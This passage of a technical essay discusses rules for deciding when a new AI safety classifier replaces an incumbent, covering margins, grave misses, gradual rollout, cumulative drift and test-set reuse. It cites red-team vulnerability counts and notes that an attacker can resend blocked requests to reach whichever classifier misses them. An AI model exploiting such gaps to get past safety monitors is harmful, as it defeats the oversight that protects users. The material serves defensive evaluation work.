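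There seems to be little direct evidence on how well these safeguards work for safety classifiers. The effect of the limit is the easiest to estimate. If the person in the earlier example could overturn only one rejection in 20, about 10% of unacceptable challengers would be promoted instead of 24%. A developer who keeps reaching the limit probably has a bad rule and should change it before testing the next challenger.

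## Putting the conditions together in one rule

In the running example, the challenger misses fewer harms and wrongly blocks less traffic overall, but it does worse on checkpoint D and misses three more grave harms. Whether it should replace the incumbent depends on how the promotion rule combines these results.

### Four ways to combine results

- A weighted score multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. The challenger passes if its total is better than the incumbent's.
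- A list of conditions sets a limit for each result, and the challenger has to meet all of them.
- A strict order of priority compares the classifiers on the most important measure, and looks at the next measure only if they tie.
- Improvement on every measure requires the challenger to be no worse on anything and better on something.

The table shows a made-up incumbent classifier and four possible challengers. The weighted score counts a grave miss as 20, any other miss as 5 and a wrongful block as 1. The list allows at most one extra grave miss, five extra misses of other kinds and 20 extra wrongful blocks, and requires at least one count to fall. The order of priority is grave misses, then other misses, then wrongful blocks. For simplicity, the example ignores chance.

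| Classifier | Grave misses | Other misses | Wrongful blocks | Weighted score | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10 | 90 | 270 | 920 | |
| W | 13 | 60 | 150 | 710 | Weighted score only |
| X | 11 | 94 | 240 | 930 | List only |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 900 | 1,530 | Order of priority only |
| Z | 10 | 85 | 260 | 885 | All four |

Only the weighted score lets a large gain on one measure offset a large loss on another, so W passes under it despite three more grave misses. X passes only under the list, because both of its small losses are within the limits, even though together they outweigh its gain. Y passes only under the order of priority, where one fewer grave miss justifies 630 more wrongful blocks.

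A challenger that improves on every measure will also pass the other three rules, unless the list also sets a minimum standard that both classifiers miss. Requiring improvement on every measure means nobody has to agree on weights, but fewer challengers pass as the number of measures grows. If a challenger is equally likely to be slightly ahead or slightly behind on each of six independent measures, it will be ahead on all six less than 2% of the time.

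A rule that ranks its conditions by priority needs to define a tie, because two classifiers rarely have exactly the same result. Counting small differences as ties can make the rule circular. Suppose the rule compares grave misses first and wrongful blocks only if there is a tie, and a difference of one grave miss counts as a tie. Three classifiers have 10, 11 and 12 grave misses and 300, 200 and 100 wrongful blocks, respectively. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on wrongful blocks, but the first beats the third on grave misses. A developer following this rule could keep replacing classifiers forever.

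### Choosing among Anthropic's four systems

The form of the rule would have mattered for Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on three measures, and lower is better on all three. A vulnerability here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals of live traffic | Computing, relative to last generation |
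|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier reading input and output | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two-stage with probe | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

If the rule required improvement on every measure, the two-stage system could replace the last generation, but the single classifier couldn't because it needs more computing. The version with the probe could also replace the last generation, but it couldn't replace the two-stage system because it refuses more traffic. A developer following this rule could therefore end up with a different system depending on which one was ready first.

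The two-stage system would be chosen if refusals were the first priority, and the version with the probe would be chosen if either of the other measures were. Both would pass a list of conditions that allowed refusals of up to 0.1% and up to half the computing of the last generation, so the list would not decide between them. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the version with the probe offers the best trade-off. That conclusion depends on how much weight each measure gets, and they don't give any weights. It still seems reasonable, since the version with the probe saves seven-eighths of the computing and refuses one or two more requests per 10,000.

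The vulnerability counts are too small to support fine distinctions, and the single classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. The tests also differed, because the systems protected three different Claude models and the team changed the questions and the payments to testers before testing the two-stage system. The systems also compare differently when robustness is measured by the time taken to find a vulnerability. The only one in the final system took 30 hours to find, while those in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average.

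### Conditions that determine the size of the test

A developer who writes conditions also needs to know how many test items they require. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that works this out automatically. It tests each new version of a model against conditions on three quantities: the new model's accuracy *n*, the old model's accuracy *o*, and the share *d* of predictions that differ between them. A user might write:

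n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 and d < 0.10 ± 0.01

The new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one and change fewer than 10% of its predictions, with both figures measured to within one percentage point. Users can join conditions only with "and", so every rule in the system is a list of conditions that must all be met.

Each condition can come out true, false or unknown. With a tolerance of one point, the first condition is true if the measured gain is above three points, false if it is below one, and unknown in between. The user decides in advance whether to accept unknowns or reject them, which puts the burden of proof on the new model. Renggli and colleagues suggest rejecting unknowns when the aim is steady improvement, and accepting them when the aim is only to catch obviously bad models.

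To measure one model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, their basic formula requires

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled items. For a tolerance of one point and a one in 10,000 chance of error, that is about 46,000. Measuring the gain is harder because it combines two uncertain accuracies. If each takes half the tolerance and half the chance of error, the number rises to about 198,000.

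The condition on *d* makes the test much cheaper. If the models disagree on at most a share *p* of items, the gain can't vary as much from sample to sample, and the number falls to

N = ln(4/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

With *p* at 10%, this gives about 21,900 items. People need to label only the items on which the models disagree, about 2,190. If two safety classifiers disagreed on no more than 3% of items, roughly as in the running example, the developer would need about 7,000 items and 210 labels.

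For a classifier with two verdicts, the conditions also limit introduced errors. The share of changed verdicts is the introduced share plus the repaired share. Combining this with the earlier formula for the accuracy gain gives

introduced share = (d − (n − o)) / 2

In the running example, this is (2.9% − 1.1%)/2, or 0.9%, which matches the 90 introduced errors. If we ignore the tolerances, the conditions above allow at most 4%. The limit on changes has a drawback, because it would also reject a challenger that repaired 12% of items and broke none.

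Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text. Three versions of a rule requiring a two-point gain kept the seventh model in place, in line with the test results, although the developer would presumably have preferred the eighth. For safety classifiers, the main limitation is that accuracy counts missed harms and wrongful blocks equally. A developer could address this with separate conditions for harmful and harmless items.

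### Target metrics and guardrail metrics

Companies that run experiments on their users have a similar problem, since a change may raise one number that matters and lower another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. In these experiments, some randomly chosen users get the change and others don't. Spotify's rule recommends releasing the change if:

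1. At least one target metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment fails, for example because the two groups have unexpected sizes.

A classifier developer could use overall recall and the false-positive rate as targets, with recall on each checkpoint and on grave harms as guardrails. The third condition in Spotify's rule blocks a release if a loss is statistically significant, even when it is smaller than the margin, a case that non-inferiority tests leave open. The quality checks would include confirming that both classifiers scored every item.

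Since success on any one target is enough, each extra target gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the 5% error rate among the targets. Guardrails don't need this correction, but they do need more data, for the same reasons as tests on every checkpoint. For guardrails, they divide the permitted chance of wrongly rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With six guardrails and an overall 80% chance of accepting a good change, each test must have a 97% chance of passing it.

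Spotify could have used a weighted score, which researchers call an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues object that developing a good one takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that a complicated score makes results hard to understand. A weakness of their own rule is that a tiny proven gain on one target is enough to pass, but even an enormous gain can't make up for a guardrail result that is slightly too uncertain.

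### Two acceptance gates for safety classifiers

Sandoval and Topcu accepted an update to the add-on that corrects a classifier's verdicts only if it met two conditions. They mixed a new category of harm into test traffic until a monitor raised an alarm, then retrained the add-on with 300 newly labelled items. The update passed if, on a separate block of 300 labelled items, recall was at most five points below its level before the new harm appeared and the false-positive rate was at most five points above its earlier level. If the update failed, they added another 300 labels and tried again, up to four attempts in all. Of 100 such episodes, 79 ended with an accepted update, 64 of them on the first attempt.

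The gate is weaker than these numbers suggest. Only some of the 300 items were harmful, so the recall estimates had standard errors of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. With a standard error of five points, the gate would fail about 16% of updates that lost no recall and pass about 16% of those that lost ten points. When Sandoval and Topcu repeated the experiment with more labels and different samples, three of the 79 repaired episodes failed and 11 of the other 21 succeeded. For an update that lost no recall, a developer would need about 400 harmful items to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under five points. At the proportion of harmful items in one of Sandoval and Topcu's blocks, that means labelling about 2,500 items.

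The gate also compares an update's recall with recall before the new harm appeared, rather than with the incumbent's current recall. Eight of the 79 accepted updates lowered recall, by up to four points. The gate would also reject an update that raised recall from 65% to 75% if recall had been 81% before the new harm appeared. Sandoval and Topcu respond to a rejection by fine-tuning the classifier itself.

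They tried this on one episode, with five random seeds. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's average recall from 76% to 83%, but its false-positive rate exceeded the limit with four of the five seeds. With a refitted add-on, the fine-tuned classifier passed with all five seeds on the larger test set, at a recall of 79%. On that data, the fine-tuned classifier without the add-on would have ranked first under a weighted score if a missed harm counted for more than about five wrongful blocks, but it failed the list of conditions regardless of how much a missed harm counted.

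The security company Sangfor uses a list of conditions in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its pipeline, which retrains the safety classifier whenever staff confirm a new kind of attack or harm. The new version goes into service if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the pipeline generates new training data. If the version fails in any other way, the pipeline gives it a round of corrective training. A person takes over after a second failure, which happened with one of 15 threats from April to June 2026.

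The condition on earlier threats works like a margin rule, applied to kinds of attack instead of checkpoints. Its five-point margin is wide, since a fall in F1 from 98 to 93 means 3.7 times as many errors for each harm caught. The rule also has no separate limit on grave misses and no allowance for uncertainty in the measured scores.

### A complete rule, applied to the example

None of these rules covers severity, checkpoints and human review together. The example rule below covers all three, but a developer would have to choose their own limits before the test.

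1. Fair comparison: both classifiers score the same items from every checkpoint in use. The developer sets both thresholds in the same way, and a deliberately weakened classifier fails the test.
2. Adjudication: reviewers who can't see the verdicts settle the label and severity of every disputed item before anyone calculates a result.
3. Overall gain: the 95% interval shows an improvement in recall or in the false-positive rate. The other measure is worse by no more than one point for recall or half a point for the false-positive rate, again judged by the interval.
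4. Worst checkpoint: on every checkpoint, the interval rules out a loss of recall greater than two points.
5. Grave errors: the challenger introduces no more grave misses than it repairs. If it introduces more, but the difference could easily be chance, the developer tests both classifiers on at least 300 more grave requests.
6. Other errors: the weighted total of the remaining errors, adjusted to live traffic, doesn't rise.
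7. Decision: the developer promotes a challenger that meets every condition and rejects one that clearly fails any of them. Otherwise the incumbent stays while the developer collects specified evidence by a set date.

Adjudicating the labels comes early because every later count depends on them. The first condition protects the challenger as well as users. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that a badly built challenger can make a policy of replacement look worthless.

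Suppose the comparison was fair and the reviewers confirmed the original labels and grades. The challenger then gets these results:

| Condition | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gain | Recall up 2.0 points (interval 0.3 to 3.7); false-positive rate down 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | Pass |
| Worst checkpoint | Recall up 4.4 to 6.0 points on A, B and C; down 7.6 on D (3.5 to 11.7) | Fail |
| Grave errors | Four introduced, one repaired | More evidence needed |
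| Other errors | One fewer serious miss, 22 fewer minor misses, 90 fewer wrongful blocks | Pass |

The developer rejects the challenger as proposed, because even the most favourable end of the interval on D is a loss of 3.5 points. Adding grave test items couldn't change that. The fourth result doesn't depend on the weights, because the challenger makes fewer errors of every remaining kind.

Most simpler rules would have promoted the new classifier. It is 1.1 points more accurate, which would satisfy a condition of n − o > 0 with a tolerance of one point. On live traffic, its weighted error total is far lower than the incumbent's, even when a grave miss counts as 100 wrongful blocks. A rule like Spotify's would have stopped it only if someone had made the checkpoints or the grave misses guardrails.

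This challenger passes on A, B and C only because its gains there are large. A challenger that only matches the incumbent would need far more than 250 harmful items per checkpoint to pass with a two-point margin, as calculated earlier.

### Options besides yes and no

A rejection rules out only replacing the incumbent everywhere, so the same two classifiers can still be used in other ways. The table assumes that wrongful blocks are spread evenly over the four checkpoints.

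| Arrangement | Missed harms | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent everywhere | 100 | 270 |
| Challenger everywhere | 80 | 180 |
| Incumbent on D, challenger elsewhere | 61 | About 203 |
| Flag whatever either classifier flags | 50 | 330 |
| Flag whatever either flags on D, challenger elsewhere | 56 | About 218 |
| Flag only what both classifiers flag | 130 | 120 |

Keeping the incumbent on D and using the challenger on the other checkpoints leaves 25 misses on D and 36 on the rest. This combination misses fewer harms than either classifier alone and still blocks less harmless traffic than the incumbent. But it counts as a new challenger, so it has to pass the rule itself. If three of the four new grave misses were on D and the repaired one was elsewhere, the combination would introduce one grave miss and repair one, so it would pass the fifth condition. The developer should confirm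 the result on fresh items, because picking the better classifier for each checkpoint after seeing the scores makes the combination look better than it is. Someone also has to maintain two classifiers and decide which one to use for the next checkpoint.

Flagging whatever either classifier flags still catches every harm the incumbent caught, but it wrongly blocks 60 more items in the test than the incumbent does. In a million live items with one in 1,000 harmful, it would catch 50 more harms than the incumbent and wrongly block 6,660 more items, or about 133 for each extra harm caught. That could be acceptable for weapons requests but not for insults. The service also has to run both classifiers, though this takes little extra compute if one of them is a probe.

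A less drastic way to combine two classifiers is to average their scores. Cunningham and colleagues' final system does this for exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with every system set to the same refusal rate, a probe combined with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than two ordinary classifiers combined, apparently because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well. So a new classifier that often disagrees with the current one may be useful in combination with it, even if replacing the current one would be risky.

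If the evidence is incomplete, the developer can defer the decision and may be able to patch the current classifier in the meantime. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a defence with two layers that its developers update at different speeds. They release signatures, which match known attacks, as soon as a problem appears. They take longer to release changes to the machine-learning detectors because an update can shift the detectors' verdicts in unexpected ways.

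### Gradual rollout and rollback

A challenger that passes every test can take over traffic in stages. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a typical sequence for a system that screens AI agents. An update must first meet fixed thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. After a review, it runs in shadow mode and then makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic. If it does worse at any stage, the developer stops the rollout and keeps or restores the earlier version.

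The shadow stage can reveal faults that tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments with software updates for robots, shadow running caught 25 faults per run that isolated tests had missed, including eight cases of a fault that those tests never detected.

The limited stage, often called a canary release, is much better at revealing wrongful blocks than missed harms. Suppose a service handles a million items a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and sends 5% to the challenger. In one day the challenger would score about 50 harmful items and 49,950 harmless ones. It would wrongly block about 1,000 items, enough to measure that rate well, but it would add only one or two missed harms, and probably no grave ones. A small release is mainly useful for limiting the damage from a bad classifier. Little theory exists to guide such releases, and *Retrain, Alert,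 or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely studied them for models whose traffic is changing during the comparison.

If the service assigns each request to one of the two classifiers at random, an attacker can resend a blocked request until the other classifier scores it. With enough attempts, the attacker gets through whenever either classifier would miss the request. In the example, this is true of 130 of the 1,000 harmful items, which is more than either classifier misses alone. Assigning each account to one classifier makes this harder, though an attacker can open several accounts.

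Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, is quickest if that version has been kept running. The developers of the two-layer defence release each new version alongside the old one and move customers over gradually, so they can send traffic back at once. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) warns that restoring a model may also mean restoring everything it depends on. For a safety classifier, that includes the threshold, the preprocessing and, if the classifier is a probe, the matching version of the monitored model.

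A strict rule is still needed when rollback is possible, because rollback works only if someone notices the problem. In an experiment with robot software, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared testing updates in advance with adopting every update and reversing any that lowered performance by more than 15%. Each run included three deliberately harmful updates. The reversal rule caught all three in three of the four runs and none in the other, where performance never fell far enough to trigger it. A classifier's misses are harder to detect than a drop in the robots' measured performance, because users complain about wrongful blocks but nobody who gets help with a weapon reports it. A developer who relies on complaints may therefore reverse a classifier that blocks too much and keep one that misses too much. Running the old classifier in shadow after the switch would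 help, because people could then read a sample of what only the old one flags.

### Whether strict rules protect a worse incumbent

Each condition makes the rule more likely to reject a good challenger. Until the challenger is deployed, the incumbent keeps making errors that the challenger would have avoided, as in the network-traffic replays. Sangfor's old classifier had an F1 score of 22 on one kind of misinformation, and its replacement scored 99. Ming and colleagues report that their pipeline produces an update in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Two extra weeks of testing would delay each update by more time than the pipeline saves.

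In the running example, suppose the service, which handles a million items a day, spends ten days testing additional grave requests, and that live traffic has the same mix of severities as the test. Compared with promoting the challenger everywhere, waiting would allow about 230 additional serious and minor misses and 100,000 additional wrongful blocks. It would also prevent 30 grave misses, but only if the four-to-one split wasn't due to chance.

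Without a strict rule, however, many apparent improvements are false. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how many on five collections of ordinary prediction tasks, some of them medical. It counted an improvement as false if the updated model did no better than the old one on held-out data. When every update with a better validation score was accepted, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. That share fell to 1.7% or less when separate data were used to choose and to judge each update, and a cautious estimate of the gain had to exceed half a point.

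Among updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than two points. These rates would probably be lower for a single challenger fixed in advance, because the simple rule picked the best of many candidates and judged it on the same data. The figures also don't show how many real improvements the stricter gate rejected. But they suggest that the stricter gate does little harm when the gain is large, since a large gain is easy to prove, and is most useful when the gain is small and there is less to lose by waiting.

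The burden of proof could therefore depend on how well the incumbent is working. While its recall stays above a floor set in advance, unclear results count against the challenger. If its recall falls below the floor, only clear evidence of a loss blocks promotion under the overall and checkpoint conditions. The condition on grave errors does not change. A developer who wants a particular launch could misuse this rule by declaring an emergency, so the floor should apply to recall as measured on a fixed schedule by someone outside the launch team.

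## What happens after many replacements

The example rule covers a single replacement, but a developer may make many. Sangfor's pipeline handled 15 new threats in three months. Even if a rule gives the wrong result for few individual challengers, the classifier can still get steadily worse over many replacements.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a rule accepts any challenger whose recall is at most one point below the incumbent's. Each promoted challenger becomes the next incumbent, so ten replacements could lower recall from 90% to 80% and double the missed harms without breaking the rule. That is the most recall could fall, but if the 95% confidence interval must exclude a one-point loss, a challenger that truly loses a full point will pass only about one time in 40. With a large enough test, though, a challenger that loses half a point will usually pass, and ten such replacements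 would lower recall by five points.

The example rule lets each challenger lose up to two points of recall on any checkpoint, so small losses can add up over many replacements. For example, all four checkpoints might start at 90% recall, and each of ten replacements might lower recall on checkpoint D by one point, raise it on A, B and C by half a point, and slightly reduce wrongful blocks. With enough test items, each challenger could pass. After the tenth replacement, recall would be 95% on A, B and C but 80% on D, while overall recall would have risen to 91.25%.

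A weighted total is safer in this respect if the weights stay the same and the rule allows no increase. If no total is higher than the one before, the tenth can't be higher than the first, except through measurement error. But the decline on D may not show in the total, because gains elsewhere can offset it.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether it would also affect medical software that its makers keep retraining. They expected the risk to be greater than with drugs because software is quicker and easier to change.

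They simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic classifier. A version counted as acceptable if it was better on recall or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. They compared several approval policies:

- Fixed keeps the first version forever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Reset tests each proposal against the version now in use.
- Baseline tests each proposal against the first version only.
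- BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests each proposal against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.

In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Two consecutive steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each step looked like a fair trade on its own. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows recall at the end of each simulation. Specificity was within half a point of recall in every case.

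| Policy | Recall after steady decline | Recall after ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Reset most resembles an ordinary promotion rule. In the first simulation, it made about nine replacements and lost about seven points on both measures. Baseline prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second simulation. The first version there was weak, so almost any proposal could beat it, including ones worse than the version in use. Baseline made about 42 replacements, compared with about three for Reset.

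### Comparing with a fixed reference as well

These results suggest that a challenger should have to pass comparisons with both the incumbent and a fixed reference, such as the last classifier to get a full review. If the rule allows recall to be at most one point below the incumbent's and two points below the reference's, recall can fall by about two points in total, however many replacements the developer makes.

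The developer should adopt a new reference whenever a classifier proves clearly better than the old one. Otherwise, if recall has risen from 90% to 96%, a reference still at 90% would allow a gradual decline to 88%. A version that is merely not much worse than the reference shouldn't become the new reference, because small losses could then add up over many replacements.

The developer also has to run the reference on the same test items as the challenger instead of relying on the reference's old score, so someone must keep a working copy of the reference. This is easy for a classifier that reads text. If the reference is a probe and the model it monitored has been retired, the best substitute may be to train the old probe design on the new model.

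Even with a fixed reference, repeated attempts raise the chance of approving an unacceptable challenger. If a test passes 5% of unacceptable challengers and a team submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even if each test uses fresh items. BAC limits this risk with an error budget. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. Feng and colleagues set the budget at 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 proposals, or about 1.3% per proposal if spread evenly. They don't recommend an unlimited window, because the budget would run out and the policy would stop approving even good proposals.

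This caution can slow improvement. In a third simulation, the company retrained its classifier as more data arrived, so most proposals were real improvements. All the policies that allowed replacements ended with recall of about 95%, but the cautious ones took longer to reach it. Average recall over the whole period was 92% under Blind, 84% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC. A developer whose early classifiers are poor would do better to start with looser limits and tighten them later.

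BAC also failed when the traffic kept changing in a way that altered which version was better. Bad proposals looked good when they were tested, so its final recall was 63%, compared with 77% for never replacing the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, points out that guarantees of this kind hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Attackers adapt to safety classifiers, so a developer can't count on that. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between, but safety classifiers would probably need reviews more often.

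### Why a reused test set flatters the winner

Suppose a developer tests 20 challengers on the same 1,000 harmful items, and each has a true recall of 90%. By chance, some will score above 90% and others below. The standard error is 0.95 points, and the best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the winner's measured recall will be about 91.8%. On fresh items, its recall would average 90%.

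Successive challengers usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) notes that updates to an algorithm are likely to be highly correlated when their training data and methods overlap. In the running example, the two classifiers miss 50 of the same harms, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. If all 20 challengers were that similar, the winner would look about 1.3 points better than it is.

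The problem gets worse when developers use each result to design the next challenger. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test set gives a reliable estimate only if the classifier was chosen independently of it. Choosing settings by their test scores breaks that independence, even if nobody trains on the test items.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which a competitor submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that score at least half right, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, with 400 random submissions and 4,000 test items, the combination would get about 57% of those items right, but only about half of any others. A developer who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps those that raise the test score is unintentionally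 doing something similar.

In practice the damage may be smaller. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition. They suggest that people learn little about a test set's quirks if they use it only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

### Fresh items, locked items and limited feedback

The most reliable remedy is to use fresh items for each decision. Feng and colleagues test proposals only on data collected after the company has submitted them, so the data can't have influenced their design. For a safety classifier, fresh items also add new kinds of attack. Old and new scores become hard to compare, but that matters less if each test includes the incumbent and the fixed reference alongside the challenger.

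Fresh test items are expensive to produce, and the most serious kinds are scarce. A developer can instead reuse a test set that is kept from the training team. People outside that team hold the items, run them only for promotion decisions, and retire them after a set number of uses. This works only if the training team learns little from each result. Once the team has read a missed request and fixed its cause, that request is no longer a fair test. Such items should move to the training or development data, and the next challenger should be tested on similar ones.

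The Ladder mechanism limits what the developer learns from each test. Blum and Hardt designed it for competition leaderboards, and it works like this:

1. The organiser scores a new submission on the hidden test items.
2. If the score beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin, the organiser reveals it, and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the organiser just repeats the previous best.

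A competitor therefore can't learn from small chance differences. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, which is about 0.9 points of recall in the running example. The developer would see the challenger's two-point gain but not a half-point gain.

With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the error depends on the logarithm of that number, so the same increase raises the limit by only about a quarter. The protection is weaker if one person can submit from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with five teams working on challengers should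 therefore give them one shared record to beat.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can query only through a program. Their main method, Thresholdout, checks whether a result on the training data also holds on the test data. If it does, the developer gets only a confirmation; otherwise, the developer gets the test-set result with random noise added. The number of queries developers can safely make grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of times they overfit stays within a limit.

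A second method gives the developer only yes-or-no answers, such as whether accuracy is above a certain level. A promotion rule needs little more than that. Ten yes-or-no answers have at most 1,024 possible combinations, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different next challengers. The test stays valid if it is strict enough to allow for all of them. If every answer so far has been "no", only one combination is possible, so a run of plain rejections reveals very little. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* develops this approach for medical algorithms, where test sets are often small. The developer learns only whether each update was approved.

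All of these methods guard against overfitting to the test items. They don't help if the items are out of date, so even a carefully protected test set eventually needs replacing.

### When the standard moves

Some maintenance systems change their own standard after each update. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by running their add-on through a series of simulated attacks, each with a different category of harm. When an update passed the acceptance gate, its measured recall and false-positive rate became the standard for the next one. The monitor also began counting the latest harm as part of normal traffic.

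They ran five of these chains:

| Accepted repairs | How the chain ended | Harmful campaigns' share of "normal" traffic at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No alarm, on fraud | 54% |
| 3 | No alarm, on material harm | 43% |
| 3 | No update passed, on violence | 38% |
| 2 | No update passed, on fraud | 32% |
| 0 | No update passed, on stereotypes | 0% |

The share in the last column counts everything the campaigns added, including some items that the policy allows. Each repair may lower recall by up to five points, so four repairs could in principle lower it by 20. The record of each chain lists its repairs, labelling costs and outcome but not its recall, so it is unclear whether, or how far, recall fell.

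The two chains that ended without an alarm are the more worrying. In separate tests against clean traffic, the monitor had raised an alarm in all ten runs with fraud and all ten with material harm. In the chains, the same kinds of attack arrived after several others had become part of normal traffic, and the monitor's counts didn't rise. The earlier repairs may have taught the add-on to handle them, or the level of trouble that the monitor treats as normal may have risen. Nobody can tell which, because the system collects labels only after an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu accept that they can't confirm the attacks that raised no alarm were harmless. A developer could avoid this by having people label a random sample on a schedule, even when there has been no alarm.

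Drift can also be too slow to detect by comparing each version with the one before it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept learning from its own harmless web tasks. Over more than 800 updates, the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The average rise was about 0.004 percentage points per update, which no practical test of one update could measure. Comparing the latest version with the first makes the change much easier to see. A classifier that retrains every night could drift in the same way.

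### Two proposed measures for a series

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey about agents that update their own memory, tools or models, proposes measures for tracking such changes. It describes them as proposals, not established metrics. Two of the measures apply fairly easily to classifiers.

The Safe Promotion Rate is the share of promotions that met a declared safety test:

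Safe Promotion Rate = safe promotions / all promotions

If a developer made ten replacements and a later audit found eight acceptable, one unacceptable and one impossible to assess, the rate of acceptable replacements would be 80%, and the report should mention the unassessed case. If the developer made no replacements, the rate is undefined, so a developer can't claim a perfect record by never replacing anything.

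The rate counts a slightly bad replacement the same as a disastrous one and ignores good challengers that the developer rejected. A developer could also raise it by making many trivial replacements. Feng and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own work, where a company could switch back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other. They therefore divided bad approvals by the number of proven improvements (plus one), because that number is harder to inflate.

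Boundary Drift measures how far the current version of a system has moved from the first version in its decisions. The developer runs both versions on the same fixed set of test cases and calculates a distance between their answers. For a classifier, the simplest distance is the share of verdicts that differ. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts have changed since the first version, the drift is 6%.

Chen and colleagues stress that this shows how much the classifier has changed, not whether it has improved. The 60 changes could all be repaired errors or all be new ones. If the test cases are labelled, the developer can count repaired and new errors separately, as in an ordinary comparison, but with the first classifier in place of the incumbent. The fixed set of test cases needs the same protection as any other reused test set, or developers will gradually fit their classifiers to it.

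### A rule that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have had to decide how much of this a company may do on its own. Feng and colleagues explain that the FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which couldn't change without another review. In 2019 it proposed an alternative, a forerunner of its predetermined change control plans. A company would submit its software with a description of the changes it expected to make and an algorithm change protocol, which would explain how it would check that each change was safe and effective. Once the FDA had approved both documents, the company could release changes that followed them without another review.

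The 2019 proposal didn't specify what a protocol had to contain, and Feng and colleagues' simulations show why that matters. Reset and Baseline both sound reasonable, but each let performance fall in one of the simulations. Feng and colleagues also point out that a company has good reason to describe its expected changes as broadly as it can.

A developer of safety classifiers could write a similar plan. The automatic rule might cover retraining the same design on new examples of a known harm, while a new policy, a new monitored model or a new way of setting thresholds would need a full review. The main difference is that the FDA approves a medical company's plan. A developer that writes, applies and interprets its own plan can also quietly change it, so it would help if someone outside the company held a dated copy.

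### What records to keep

An auditor who sees only the promoted classifiers can't tell whether a winner was the first challenger or the best of 20. The record therefore has to include the rejected ones. For every challenger, promoted or not, the developer should keep:

- the exact version of the classifier, with its threshold, preprocessing and the monitored models it was tested on
- the version of the promotion rule and policy in force, and the date when each took effect
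- which test items the developer used, and how many earlier decisions had used them
- both classifiers' verdicts on each item, not just the totals
- the reviewers' labels and grades, any later corrections, and the version of any model that acted as a judge
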